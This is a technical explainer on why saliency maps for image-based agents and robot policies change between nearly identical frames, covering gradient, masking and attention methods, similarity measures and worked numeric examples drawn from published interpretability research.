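# Unstable saliency maps of vision-based agents: causes, tests and use in audits

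## How saliency maps are computed for agents that act on images

A saliency map scores each region of an image by how much it matters to a neural network's output. Researchers usually draw the map as a heatmap over the image. They first developed the technique for image classifiers and later applied it to agents, which are networks that play video games, steer cars or move robot arms based on camera images. These networks have no readable rules, so engineers have few direct ways to find out whether a robot is reacting to a cup or to the wallpaper behind it, and a heatmap seems to be one of them.

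An agent's saliency map can change when its behaviour does not. In an invented example, a robot arm has to pick up a red cup. On one camera frame it moves two centimetres forward, and the map is brightest over the cup. On the next frame, after a slight flicker in the light, the arm makes the same movement, but the map is brightest over a bottle at the edge of the table. Published measurements come close to this case. The procedure that produced the map may be at fault, or the network may really have switched from one object to the other and still produced the same movement. Nobody can tell which from the two maps alone, and a first step is to know exactly what the scores in them are.

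### What there is to explain

An agent's policy is the learned function that maps images (and sometimes a written instruction or a memory of earlier frames) to an action. In a video game the set of actions is finite. The network outputs a raw number, or logit, for each action, and a softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities P(a) = exp(z(a)) / Σ exp(z(b)), where the sum runs over all actions b. Many agents also output a value estimate V, a forecast of the total reward from the current state onward. Others output an action-value Q(a) for each action, a forecast of the total reward after taking action a now. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) gives the standard definition of an action's advantage as Q(a) − V, the expected reward the action adds over the policy's usual behaviour.

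Robot actions, by contrast, are continuous. A vision-language-action model is a large model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot motion. One widely studied example, π0.5, predicts 16 future actions at a time in the set-up used in *Embodied Interpretability* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026). Each action consists of seven joint angles and a gripper command. The "output" of a policy may therefore mean one logit, all the logits together, a value estimate or a stretch of motion, and a saliency map explains whichever of these its maker chose.

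### Gradients

The simplest explanation method picks a single output number f and differentiates it with respect to every pixel p of the image I:

S(p) = |∂f(I) / ∂I(p)|

Computing a gradient saliency map takes one backward pass through the network. A high score means that a tiny change in that pixel would change the output, but it does not measure the effect of removing the object at that place. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) argue in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* that following the gradient tends to lead away from realistic images, so the scores may reflect sensitivity to physically meaningless changes.

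Computing a saliency map for a robot first requires reducing its motion to one number. *STAR* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) averages the predicted actions into a vector u and differentiates the component of u along its current direction, which is held fixed. A pixel that would only turn u sideways therefore scores zero. The saliency map also depends on which input the gradients are taken with respect to. In *See like a Robot* (2026), a policy receives both colour images and a map of 3D coordinates. Gradients with respect to the coordinates concentrated on the target object, while gradients with respect to colour spread more broadly over the same scene.

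Plain gradients also fail where a network has saturated. Once the output has levelled off, its slope is close to zero even for the pixels that brought it there. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017 and which Cheng and colleagues list among the options for agents, adds up the slopes along a straight path from a baseline image I₀, often plain black, to the real one:

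S(p) = (I(p) − I₀(p)) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(I₀ + α(I − I₀)) / ∂I(p) dα

The scores sum to f(I) − f(I₀), so the map divides the difference in f between the real image and the baseline among the pixels. The scores therefore depend on the choice of baseline. If the baseline is black, every black pixel scores zero, whatever its role in the game.

Layer-wise relevance propagation redistributes the output score backward through the network, layer by layer, under rules that keep the total constant. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) uses it as the main method because the maps are sharper than gradient maps and take less computation than maps made by repeatedly hiding parts of the image.

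### Masking

Hiding parts of the image is the other large family, and it is easier to grasp. In occlusion, the oldest version, a small patch slides across the image and the network runs again at each position. If q is the action-value of the action that the agent chose on the full image, and I′ is the image with the patch in place, the score is

S(p) = q(I) − q(I′)

Occlusion measures how far the network's output falls when a patch covers a region of the image. But a grey patch also adds new edges and a new colour to the image, and the network may respond to those.

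Greydanus and colleagues tried to remove information without adding any. They blurred the image only around a point (i, j):

I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A(I) ⊙ M

Here A(I) is a blurred copy of the whole frame, M is a soft round spot centred on (i, j) with values between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. In the game of Pong, a blur on the ball leaves the policy less certain of where the ball is. The score is half the squared distance between the two sets of logits:

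S(i, j) = ½ ‖logits(I) − logits(I′)‖²

Greydanus et al. (2018) blurred a small patch of the frame and measured how much the agent's output changed. They repeated this at every fifth pixel and enlarged the resulting map. Like the gradient method, this approximates how steeply the output changes as the image changes, but here the change is a blur, which a human viewer can interpret. The maps were good enough to expose agents that had learned to read hint pixels planted in the frame.

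Replacing the logits with the value estimate gives a second map, ½ (V(I) − V(I′))², which can look quite different from the policy map for the same network and frame. In Space Invaders, the policy map highlighted an alien as the agent began to aim at it, while the value map still highlighted an opponent that the agent had just shot. The blur changes only the current frame, not the agent's memory of earlier frames. As the ball approached in Pong, the map highlighted the agent's paddle and almost nothing of the ball, which Greydanus and colleagues attribute to the ball's fully predictable path. A dark region in such a map means that the current frame adds little there, not necessarily that the agent ignores the object.

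The Greydanus score also lumps all the actions together, since a change in any logit raises it. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, objected that a map for one action should show effects on that action. Their method, SARFA, first applies a softmax to the action-values and measures how much probability the chosen action â loses under masking:

Δp = P(â | I) − P(â | I′)

It then sets the chosen action aside, rescales the probabilities of the others so that they sum to one, and computes how far masking has shifted them. The measure D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for two identical distributions and grows as they move apart. Two last steps turn this into a score:

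K = 1 / (1 + D)

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

The harmonic mean in the last line is high only if both Δp and K are high. Suppose that masking a region lowers the chosen action's probability by 0.5, so Δp = 0.5. If the relative probabilities of the other actions stay the same, K is 1 and the score is 0.67. If masking also changes them so that D = 4, K drops to 0.2 and the score to 0.29.

Puri and colleagues illustrate the difference with a chess position in which the engine Stockfish moves a bishop to trap a rook and a queen. Removing White's own queen from the board worsens nearly every move alike, so the older scores mark it as important and SARFA does not. Removing a certain black pawn makes a different bishop move attractive, so SARFA discounts the pawn. Discounting it is debatable, because someone who wants to know why the engine preferred its move to that alternative might well want the pawn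 in the map.

In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) found the same difference in video games. None of the SARFA maps they inspected marked the on-screen score as relevant, whereas the other masking methods regularly did. The score indicates how well the game is going, so it matters for the value of the state, but much less for whether to go left or right. An auditor who treats the difference between the two maps as a contradiction has misread them, because each may be correct about a different quantity.

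Other masking methods differ mainly in what they hide. RISE applies many random masks to the image and gives each pixel the average output over the masks that left it visible. Zhang and colleagues apply a related method to robot policies, using the change in predicted motion as the output. LIME cuts the image into irregular patches, deletes combinations of them and fits a simple model to the results, whose weights become the scores. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) differs more from the others because it scores parts of a robot policy's input by their effect on the whole task. A region can change the robot's next movement without affecting whether it completes the task, and these rankings predicted success and failure better than rankings by the immediate change in action.

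### Attention weights

Most recent robot policies are transformers, and a transformer produces something that resembles a saliency map as a by-product. It cuts the image into patches, represents each as a vector called a token, and at every layer updates each token with a weighted average of others. The weights are softmax(QKᵀ / √d), where Q and K are two learned projections of the tokens and d is their dimension. Zhang and colleagues average these weights over the layer's parallel attention heads into a matrix Ā and add up what each patch i receives from all the others:

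S(i) = Σⱼ Ā(j, i)

An attention map takes little extra computation, since a single run of the policy produces it. It shows where one layer drew its information from, but not whether that information changed the action. *SLIM-0.5B* (2026) therefore presents its attention maps as a qualitative diagnostic, not as causal attribution.

A transformer also has more than one attention map. Zhang and colleagues take theirs from the last layer of the image encoder, before the written instruction enters the computation, so a new instruction for the same image would not change the map. *SLIM-0.5B* uses layer 15 and keeps the largest weight over the action tokens. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) averages over heads, 16 action queries, ten denoising steps and several layers, then subtracts the mean map of 100 reference frames. These choices are all reasonable, but differences between attention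 maps in different papers can come from them as well as from the policies.

Zhao and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that attention maps can miss what other methods detect. Their technique changes how the late layers of π0.5 combine their updates, without retraining. They masked the target object and measured the relative change in the internal state from which the model produces its action. At layer 18, the technique raised that change from 0.056 to 0.087. It also raised the share of the input gradient that fell on the object in all five test conditions. The attention maps barely changed, so an engineer who looked only at them would have concluded that the policy used the object as before.

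### Stability and faithfulness

A saliency map's stability is easily confused with its faithfulness. Stability is how little the map changes when the input image changes slightly, while faithfulness is how well the map matches what the policy's output depends on.

Stability and faithfulness do not imply each other. A method that returns the same bright disc in the middle of the frame for every image and every policy is perfectly stable but carries no information. On a camera mounted at a robot's wrist, where the gripper tends to sit in the middle of the frame, its map would look plausible. A faithful map can also be unstable. If a driving policy follows the left lane marking when it is clear and the right one otherwise, a faithful map has to jump from one side of the road to the other as the left marking fades, even if the steering angle stays the same.

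Zhang and colleagues found a milder version of the disc in practice. They picked 200 episodes in which added noise hardly altered the robot's action, put noise only into the nuisance regions (parts of the image, such as the wall, that should not affect the action) and compared the maps before and after by cosine similarity, where 1 means identical up to scale. Attention maps averaged 0.959. Maps of token norm, which score each patch by the length of its vector, averaged 0.999, the highest of the three methods tested. A second experiment made larger changes to the nuisance regions in 1,000 episodes and checked whether the map changed more when the action changed more. Token norm had the lowest correlations, 0.33 to 0.47 depending on the type of change, against 0.49 to 0.64 for attention. Their own random-mask score had the highest, 0.64 to 0.78, but this test favours it because the score is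 itself built from changes in the action. That bias does not affect the comparison between token norm and attention, in which token norm was more stable but less faithful by this measure.

### Comparing two maps

A figure such as 0.959 sounds reassuring, and it is worth seeing how little it can mean. Cosine similarity treats two maps a and b as long lists of scores and computes

cos(a, b) = Σ a(p)b(p) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

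Two maps can have a high cosine similarity even when the most important object differs between them. For example, if each map has 100 cells that all score 1 except for a single peak of 5, which is on the cup in the first map and on the bottle in the second, the cosine similarity is 108/124, or 0.87, because the other 98 cells are identical.

Rank correlation, usually Spearman's, replaces the scores with their ranks and correlates those. For the same two maps it gives −0.01, which is much closer to a viewer's judgment. On real maps it has the opposite weakness, because thousands of unimportant pixels can change rank and lower the correlation even though the bright regions agree.

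Measuring the overlap of the top-scoring pixels avoids that problem. This method keeps only the highest-scoring pixels in each map, for example the top 5%, and calculates what share of them the two maps have in common. In the cup-and-bottle case, the two maps have different highest-scoring cells, so the overlap for the single top cell is zero. However, the cut-off is arbitrary, and a pixel just below it is ignored.

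Structural similarity (SSIM) moves a small window over both maps and compares what lies inside. With m and m′ for the two means, v and v′ for the variances, w for the covariance, and c and d for small constants that prevent division by zero, each window scores

SSIM = (2mm′ + c)(2w + d) / ((m² + m′² + c)(v + v′ + d))

and the final figure is the average over windows. This rewards maps with the same local shapes. Shapes can come from the explanation method, though. Huber and colleagues also compared maps by the direction of their edges, and LIME's maps came out as very similar even after the researchers had scrambled the agent's weights. The likely reason is that LIME cuts a given image into the same patches each time, whatever the network has learned.

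Huber and colleagues first ran their measures on pairs of random maps to check how unrelated maps score, a precaution that should be routine. Rank correlation and SSIM both averaged below 0.02 for uniformly random scores. Cosine similarity would fail this check, because two unrelated maps of random scores between 0 and 1 have an expected cosine of about 0.75. A cosine far above zero is therefore not enough to show that two maps are related.

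All four measures compare the maps position by position, which is a particular problem for agents because their cameras and surroundings move. If a cup shifts ten pixels between frames and the bright spot shifts with it, the measures count this as a change even though the bright spot is still on the cup. Beylier and colleagues avoid this by adding up the scores within each labelled object, such as the ball or the paddle, and comparing the totals. This method requires labelling the objects first, and it leaves out anything without a label.

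## Why the explanation method can give a different map for nearly the same image

Two nearly identical frames can get different saliency maps because of the explanation method's arithmetic, even if the policy uses both frames in the same way. This is easiest to see with gradient maps, where an example with two pixels is enough.

### Kinks and curvature

Suppose that a network has two input pixels, x₁ and x₂, and a single output:

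f = max(10x₁, 10x₂)

At (0.501, 0.499) the output is 5.01. Only the larger pixel affects it, so the gradient is (10, 0) and the saliency map shows only the first pixel. Changing each pixel by 0.002, to (0.499, 0.501), leaves the output at 5.01 but changes the gradient to (0, 10), so the map shows only the second pixel. The cosine similarity of the two maps is zero, the lowest possible for maps without negative scores.

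Both maps are correct. A gradient measures how the output responds to a small change in each pixel, and at the first image, raising x₂ by 0.001 has no effect on the output. Using integrated gradients does not remove the instability. On the straight path from a black baseline at (0, 0) to the first image, x₁ is the larger pixel throughout, so the scores are (5.01, 0), compared with (0, 5.01) for the second image.

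Ordinary networks contain this function. A common building block of image networks is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which passes on its input if the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise. As long as pixel values are not negative, two such units reproduce the example:

f = relu(10x₂) + relu(10x₁ − 10x₂)

The first unit contributes the gradient (0, 10) when it is active, and the second contributes (10, −10). At the first image both are active, and their gradients add up to (10, 0). At the second image only the first is active, which leaves (0, 10). A ReLU network with millions of units behaves the same way. Each combination of active and inactive units defines a region of the input space in which the network is a linear function with a single gradient map. When an image crosses the border of a region, the output changes continuously but the gradient jumps. Most of these jumps are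 probably small, since one unit among millions seldom contributes much to the gradient, but a slight change to a whole frame can switch many units at once.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, proved a limit on how far a gradient map can turn. They consider all the images for which the network's output has one particular value. In the space of possible images these form a surface, and the gradient at any image stands perpendicular to it. Where the surface bends sharply, neighbouring images with the same output have very different gradients. The surfaces of a ReLU network consist of flat pieces that meet at creases, where the curvature is infinite. To obtain a finite curvature, the proof replaces ReLU with a rounded version called softplus:

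softplus(x) = (1/β) log(1 + exp(βx))

A large β gives a sharp bend, close to ReLU, and a small β gives a gentle one. Let n be the gradient scaled to length one, and let p and q be two nearby images on the same surface. Then

‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ |λ| d(p, q) ≤ βC d(p, q)

where d is the length of the shortest path from p to q along the surface, λ is the strongest curvature of the surface near p, and C is a constant that depends on the network's weights. The proof assumes that the gradient stays clear of zero in the neighbourhood and that the surface there is in one piece.

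In the two-pixel network, the images with output 5.01 form a right angle with its corner at (0.501, 0.501). The two example images lie on different arms, each 0.002 from the corner, so they are 0.0028 apart in a straight line and 0.004 apart along the arms. Along the arms, n turns from (1, 0) to (0, 1), a change of √2, or 1.41. A smooth surface that made the same turn over the same distance would need a curvature of at least 1.41/0.004, or about 350. Dombrowski and colleagues point out that images that look almost identical can be far apart along a strongly folded surface, so the bound permits a large change of map between them.

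The inequality gives an upper bound on how much the map can change, and typical changes may be far smaller. It applies only to gradient maps of softplus networks, and only to pairs of images for which the network gives exactly the same output. For a ReLU network, β is in effect infinite, so there is no bound. In practice, an engineer can lower β while computing the map without changing the policy, which is one of several ways to smooth a map.

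The same researchers also tested how far maps can move in full-sized networks. For each of six explanation methods, including integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, they took 100 random photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and produced altered copies that looked almost the same as the originals. The saliency map of each altered copy closely resembled the map of some other photograph. For instance, an altered picture of a dog produced a map like that of a cat picture. The classifier VGG-16 assigned every altered copy to the same class as before, and the median change in its output was around 0.001. Three other networks gave comparable results. Because the researchers searched for these alterations deliberately, the experiment shows what can happen in the worst case, not what to expect from an ordinary change such as a flickering lamp.

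### Measured changes in gradient maps

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, tested both random and deliberate changes to the input. They used 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a compact image classifier, had classified correctly. For each photograph they computed maps with plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a relative of layer-wise relevance propagation that works with differences from a reference image. They capped how much any pixel could change. A typical cap was 8, presumably on the usual scale of 0 to 255, or about 3% of the range.

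When every pixel moved up or down by 8 at random, the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels before and after overlapped by less than 30% on average with all three methods. Deliberately chosen changes of the same size reduced the overlap much further. In one correctly classified image of a trailer truck, they moved the map's focus to a cloud above the truck. The predicted class stayed the same throughout, and the network's confidence hardly changed. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to disturb.

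An overlap below 30% is a less drastic change than it sounds. Classifiers of this kind usually take images of 224 × 224 pixels, so the top 1,000 are about 2% of the image, and two unrelated maps would share only about 2% of them. Ghorbani and colleagues also observed that random changes left the overall shape of the maps largely intact while scores shifted within local areas. In a picture of a cup, much of the change may therefore be among pixels of the cup. An auditor who compares maps pixel by pixel would notice far more of it than one who checks only which object is bright.

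The explanation they offer starts from the second derivatives of the network's output. If H is the matrix of second derivatives and δ a small input change, the gradient changes by about Hδ. For a linear function H is zero, and every image has the same map. For a weighted sum of the pixels passed through a single curved function, g(w·x), the score of each pixel changes by the relative amount

(w·δ) g″(w·x) / g′(w·x)

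The term w·δ sums contributions from all the pixels, so many invisible changes can add up to a large one. If w has length one and d entries of equal magnitude, and no input changes by more than ε, the sum can reach ε√d. A 224 × 224 image with three colour channels has 150,528 inputs, so √d is about 388. For the 32 × 32 images in the CIFAR-10 dataset, √d is about 55. This fits the finding that maps for CIFAR-10 images, computed on a network that the researchers trained themselves, were harder to disturb.

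The one-function model explains only part of the effect, though. In that model every pixel's score changes by the same factor, so the whole map brightens or dims and its pattern stays exactly where it was. A change of pattern requires at least two units with different weights. For the output Σ vⱼ g(wⱼ·x), the gradient is

Σ vⱼ g′(wⱼ·x) wⱼ

which is a mixture of the units' weight patterns, and an input change alters the proportions. The two-pixel network is an extreme case in which one of the patterns drops out altogether.

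Multiple units also explain how the map can change while the prediction stays the same. With a single unit, the input change that alters the map most is also the one that alters the output most. Ghorbani and colleagues show that these directions generally differ in a simple two-layer network. When they measured the angle between them for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, they found that the two could be nearly perpendicular. Two random directions among the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image are typically within a degree or two of perpendicular, so the measurement shows a lack of a link between the direction that most alters the map and the one that most alters the prediction. An unchanged action therefore doesn't guarantee an unchanged gradient map.

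A gradient map measures how sensitive the network is to tiny changes at one particular image. Changing the input produces a different image, and the new map correctly measures the sensitivity there. A large difference between the maps therefore means that the network itself is fragile near those images, not necessarily that the explanation method is broken.

Research on robust networks gives this reading some indirect support. Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, review several studies in which networks trained to withstand small input changes had gradient maps that people found easier to interpret. In their own experiments on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, they tested the reverse and found that training a network to have interpretable gradients made its predictions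 more robust. If noisy gradient maps were purely a product of the explanation method, retraining the network should not make them less noisy. However, most of the reviewed evidence is qualitative, and a map that makes sense to a viewer can still be unstable.

Even a correct gradient map may be of little use for finding out whether a robot relies on a cup. In the two-pixel network, each map gives one pixel a score of zero, although that pixel starts to determine the output once the other falls by slightly more than 0.002.

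### Changing the numbers that encode an image

So far the network could always share the blame. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, devised a test that excludes it. They trained a network to recognise MNIST digits with pixel values from 0 for black to 1 for white. Then they subtracted 1 from every pixel, so that the values ran from −1 to 0, and built a second network to match. It has the same weights w, but the biases b of its first layer compensate for the shift m:

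b₂ = b₁ − w·m

The two networks then have the same activations in the first layer and in every later layer. Their outputs and gradients are identical for every digit, so any difference between their saliency maps must come from the explanation method.

Plain gradients passed the test, as expected. Gradient × input, which multiplies each pixel's slope by its value, failed. If a network's output has a slope of 2 in every pixel, a white pixel in the old encoding scores 2 × 1 = 2 and a black one scores 0. In the new encoding, white is 0 and black is −1, so the white pixel scores 0 and the black one scores −2. The map now highlights the black background instead of the white digit.

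The variant of layer-wise relevance propagation that Kindermans and colleagues tested failed for much the same reason, since it implicitly compares each pixel with zero. Integrated gradients failed with a baseline of zeros and passed with a black baseline, because black moves from 0 to −1 along with the encoding. But the black baseline also failed when the researchers shifted the pixels in a chequered-box pattern instead of equally, because it is one uniform value. When the shift had the shape of a cat, a cat appeared in the saliency maps of a digit. One method, PatternAttribution, passed with all of these shifts because it derives its reference point from the statistics of the data, which move with the encoding.

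Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, objects that the comparison between baselines is unfair because the black baseline moves with the shift while the zero baseline stays fixed. When Tan moved the zero baseline by the same amount, the original map returned. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, state the idea formally: if one rescales or shifts the input, the baseline and the function together, the scores should not change. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) illustrates this with a model converted from Fahrenheit to Celsius. The attributions stay the same for the same actual temperatures, provided that a baseline of 32°F is converted to 0°C.

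With integrated gradients, shifting the baseline by the same m as the input keeps the map the same, whatever the shape of the shift. The difference between input and baseline doesn't change, and the gradients along the path are the same as in the original network. Tan nevertheless reports that this repair failed for a cross-shaped shift. That result contradicts the algebra, so the failure probably comes from the set-up of the experiment.

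The objection shows that the formula is not at fault, but the practical problem remains. Image pipelines often subtract an average colour from each frame before it reaches the network, so zero then stands for the average colour instead of black. Two engineers who explain equivalent policies with "a baseline of zeros" may therefore be making different comparisons without knowing it. The objection also does not help gradient × input, which has no baseline to convert. The test does not measure stability from frame to frame, because in a real flicker the pixels change and no one adjusts the biases to compensate. Kindermans and colleagues claim only that at least one harmless transformation misleads many methods, and they note that suitable normalisation of the data would fix the cases they constructed.

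### Masked images are unlike training images

A masking score depends on how the policy responds to the masked image, but training on ordinary camera frames doesn't include images with a grey square in the middle.

The resulting distortion is usually called *missingness bias*. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes a photograph of a flatworm from which researchers had removed random regions. The classifier labelled it "crossword puzzle", which the pattern of holes resembled. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows similar cases for ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. It classified the complete images correctly and assigned the masked ones to plausible but wrong classes. These are selected examples, so they demonstrate the mechanism but don't show how often it occurs.

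A masking score measures the combined effect of removing a region and adding a patch in its place. Training constrains how the policy responds to the intact frame but hardly constrains how it responds to the patch, and that response may depend on what surrounds the patch. A driving policy might respond to a grey square on a sunlit road as if it were an obstacle, but the same square might blend into the road when a cloud passes. The masking scores could then be quite different even if the policy steers identically on the two intact frames.

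*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) points out that convolutional networks need a complete, contiguous image, so a patch has to fill any hidden region, whereas a vision transformer takes the image as a set of tokens and can run without some of them. Vision transformers correctly classified the images from the ResNet-50 examples above when the researchers dropped the hidden tokens. But those models were image classifiers, and a robot policy trained only on complete sets of tokens might behave oddly when some are missing.

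### The fill colour

When a method fills in a removed part of an image, the map depends on what it fills in. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) shows that filling in zeros can give counterintuitive scores, because what zero means is arbitrary. Filling in average values gives a score of zero to any feature that is already average. Tan lists other fills used with integrated gradients, including black, white, blur, random noise, the average of the training data and, for each pixel, the colour furthest from its own. These produce visibly different maps for the same image. No colour is neutral for every network, as Tan illustrates with a classifier that distinguishes black images from white ones.

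The fill colour can also make a map jump when the policy's use of the image has not changed at all. Suppose that a policy steers by the difference in brightness between two patches of road, p and q:

f = 2(p − q)

In one frame, p is 0.45 and q is 0.50, so f is −0.10. An engineer masks each patch in turn with medium grey, 0.50. Masking p removes the difference between the patches and changes f by 0.10. Masking q changes nothing because q is already that grey, so the map shows only p. Then the light brightens slightly and both patches gain 0.05. The output is still −0.10, but p now matches the mask, so the map shows only q.

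The gradient is (2, −2) in both frames, so here the gradient map is stable and the masking map flips, though the section so far might suggest the reverse. With a black fill, the sizes of the two scores barely change, from 0.90 and 1.00 in the first frame to 1.00 and 1.10 in the second. In a dark scene, though, black would do no better than grey. Huber and colleagues measured how much the fill colour matters for agents that play Atari games.

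*Trustworthy Machine Learning* warns that filling the hole with realistic content adds new settings, such as the choice of inpainting model or blur, which have effects of their own. Sundararajan and Najmi found an extreme case outside vision. They explained a linear model that predicts the progression of diabetes from ten measurements, and represented a missing measurement by averaging over the patients in the training data who matched on the remaining ones. Once a tiny amount of noise is added, no two patients share an exact value, so a single known value leaves the patient as the only match and the other values add nothing. Averaged over all the orders in which the measurements can be revealed, each of the ten then gets the same score, including the seven that the model ignores. The model is linear, so its gradient cannot have changed, and all the instability came from the procedure for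 filling in missing measurements.

### Too few masks

Methods such as RISE and LIME use random masks, so they can give two different maps for one and the same image. The difference between two such runs is repeat-run variation. It follows from ordinary sampling theory. A RISE score is an average, so if the output varies from mask to mask with standard deviation σ and N masks leave the pixel visible, the typical error of its score is

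σ / √N

Halving the error takes four times as many masks, and each mask costs a full run of the policy.

Suppose that with unlimited masks the cup would score 0.61 and the bottle 0.60, and that σ is 0.2. With 400 masks, each score has an error of about 0.01. If the two errors are independent, the difference between the scores has an error of about 0.014, which is larger than the true difference of 0.01. A single run then ranks the bottle above the cup about 24% of the time, and two runs on the same frame give different orders roughly 36% of the time. With 10,000 masks, the error of each score falls to 0.002 and the order almost never reverses, but each run takes 25 times as much computation. On real images, neighbouring pixels share most of their masks, so their errors are correlated and the calculation is only approximate.

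Fixing the random seed makes the program return the same map on every run, but it doesn't remove the error, since another seed would have given a different map. Using the same masks for two frames is still sensible, because much of the error affects both maps alike and cancels out when they are compared. For robot policies that generate their actions from random noise, the runs with and without the mask also need to start from the same noise. Otherwise, part of the score reflects the difference in noise rather than the hidden region.

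### Two cues for one action

More masks do not help when the policy has two cues and either one is enough. Take the output

score = max(a, b)

where a is the strength of the left lane marking, say, and b that of the right one. If both are 1, masking the left marking leaves max(0, 1) = 1, and masking the right one also leaves 1. Hiding either cue changes nothing, and the map is blank although the policy depends entirely on the two markings. Now dim b to 0.8. The score is still 1, but masking a lowers it to 0.8, so a gets a score of 0.2 while b stays at zero. If the light changes so that a is at 0.8 and b at 1, the 0.2 moves to b. Across the three frames the map goes from blank to the left marking to the right marking, and the policy's output has been 1 the whole time.

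Each of these scores correctly measures the effect of hiding one cue alone. Hiding both markings together would cause the full drop of 1.0 in all three frames, but a method that hides one patch at a time does not measure this.

Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, do cover the combinations. They reveal the cues one by one in every possible order, record how much each adds when its turn comes, and average. Sundararajan and Najmi define a version, Baseline Shapley, in which a cue that is still hidden takes its value from a baseline. With a baseline of zero and a = b = 1, whichever marking comes first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each averages 0.5. With b at 0.8 the scores are

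a: ½ (1 − 0) + ½ (1 − 0.8) = 0.6

b: ½ (0.8 − 0) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0.4

When the light dims the left marking instead of the right, the left marking's baseline Shapley score falls from 0.6 to 0.4 and the right's rises from 0.4 to 0.6. Integrated gradients from the same baseline would jump from (1, 0) to (0, 1), because the stronger cue has the higher value along the whole path. Baseline Shapley is much steadier here, and its scores add up to the full output.

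Baseline Shapley is steadier, but an image cut into 14 × 14 patches has 2¹⁹⁶ combinations of hidden and visible patches, so in practice one has to sample them, which brings back sampling error. The scores also don't show whether the cues are redundant. When both cues are 1, Baseline Shapley gives each a score of 0.5, whether the policy outputs max(a, b) or the average, (a + b)/2. Yet losing one marking halves the output of the averaging policy while leaving the other policy's output unchanged, and this difference may matter more than the scores to someone assessing a car.

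### Attention weights

Attention maps involve no slopes and no masks, and they are exactly repeatable if the policy's computation is. They are unstable for another reason, which is that the weights are only half of what an attention layer uses. For each token the layer computes

output = Σⱼ A(j) v(j)

where A(j) is the attention weight on patch j and v(j) is the patch's value vector, the content that it passes on. The map displays the A(j) and leaves out the v(j).

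Suppose a robot's camera shows a cup in front of plain wallpaper. Two patches of wallpaper look alike and have the same value vector, (1, 0), and the cup has (0, 2). The attention weights are 0.5 on the left wallpaper patch, 0.1 on the right one and 0.4 on the cup, which gives the output (0.6, 0.8). If a flicker swaps the two wallpaper weights, the brightest spot on the map moves from one side of the image to the other, but the output is still (0.6, 0.8). Every later layer receives the same numbers, so the action cannot change. Large uniform surfaces such as walls, tabletops and roads consist of many patches with nearly equal value vectors, so weight can shift among them with little effect on the output.

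Attention weight can also move between patches with different content without affecting later computation. If the wallpaper vectors were (1, 0) and (1, 3), the swap would change only the second component of the output, and a later layer that uses only the first component would compute the same result. Transformers also add the output of each attention layer to the token's existing vector, so where this addition is small, even a complete rearrangement of the weights makes little difference. And some maps, such as the one that Zhang and colleagues compute, add up the attention that a patch receives from all the other tokens, including tokens that later layers hardly use when they produce the action.

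The softmax is another source of instability, because the weights for each token must sum to one. Two patches with equal raw scores each get a weight of 0.5. If the raw score of one rises by 1, the weights become 0.73 and 0.27. The other patch loses almost half its brightness on the map, although its content, value vector and raw score have not changed. If the two patches have similar value vectors, the layer's output hardly changes either.

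## Why the policy itself may rely on different parts of the image from one frame to the next

Even a perfectly faithful explanation method would produce changing maps for many agents, because their policies use different parts of the image at different moments. This is much less of an issue for image classifiers, which assign one label to a single picture. An agent works through a task over many frames, may remember earlier ones, and affects what its camera shows next through its actions.

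### Near-tied actions

In a hypothetical game, a character can jump or shoot. The logit for jumping is 4g, where g is the contrast of a gap in the floor, and the logit for shooting is 4e, where e is the contrast of an enemy. In one frame g is 0.51 and e is 0.50, so the logits are 2.04 and 2.00 and the softmax gives jumping a probability of 51%. If a flicker then swaps the two contrasts, the probability of jumping falls to 49%, and a policy that takes the most probable action shoots instead.

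The gradient map for the chosen action is (4, 0) in the first frame, entirely on the gap, and (0, 4) in the second, entirely on the enemy. Both maps are correct, but they explain different actions. The chosen action always has the largest logit, so its logit is a max function, as in the two-pixel network. This function has a kink wherever two actions tie, even if each action's logit is smooth.

Fixing the explained action in advance removes the kink. The map for jumping, for example, is (4, 0) in both frames. Puri and colleagues define SARFA for the action with the highest action-value, but an engineer can calculate it for any other action. The Greydanus score, which covers all the actions together, doesn't have this problem. An engineer can also explain the difference between the two logits, whose gradient is (4, −4) in both frames. This map shows that the gap and the enemy both matter,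 which neither single-action map does.

Suppose an agent gives jumping and shooting nearly equal probabilities, then jumps in one frame and shoots in the next. A correct map for the chosen action should change whenever the choice does, so it should change here. A correct map for jumping should hardly change, but in the second frame it explains a jump that never happened. If the shot was a mistake, an auditor also needs the map for shooting. Printing the action probabilities next to each map would at least show that the choice was close.

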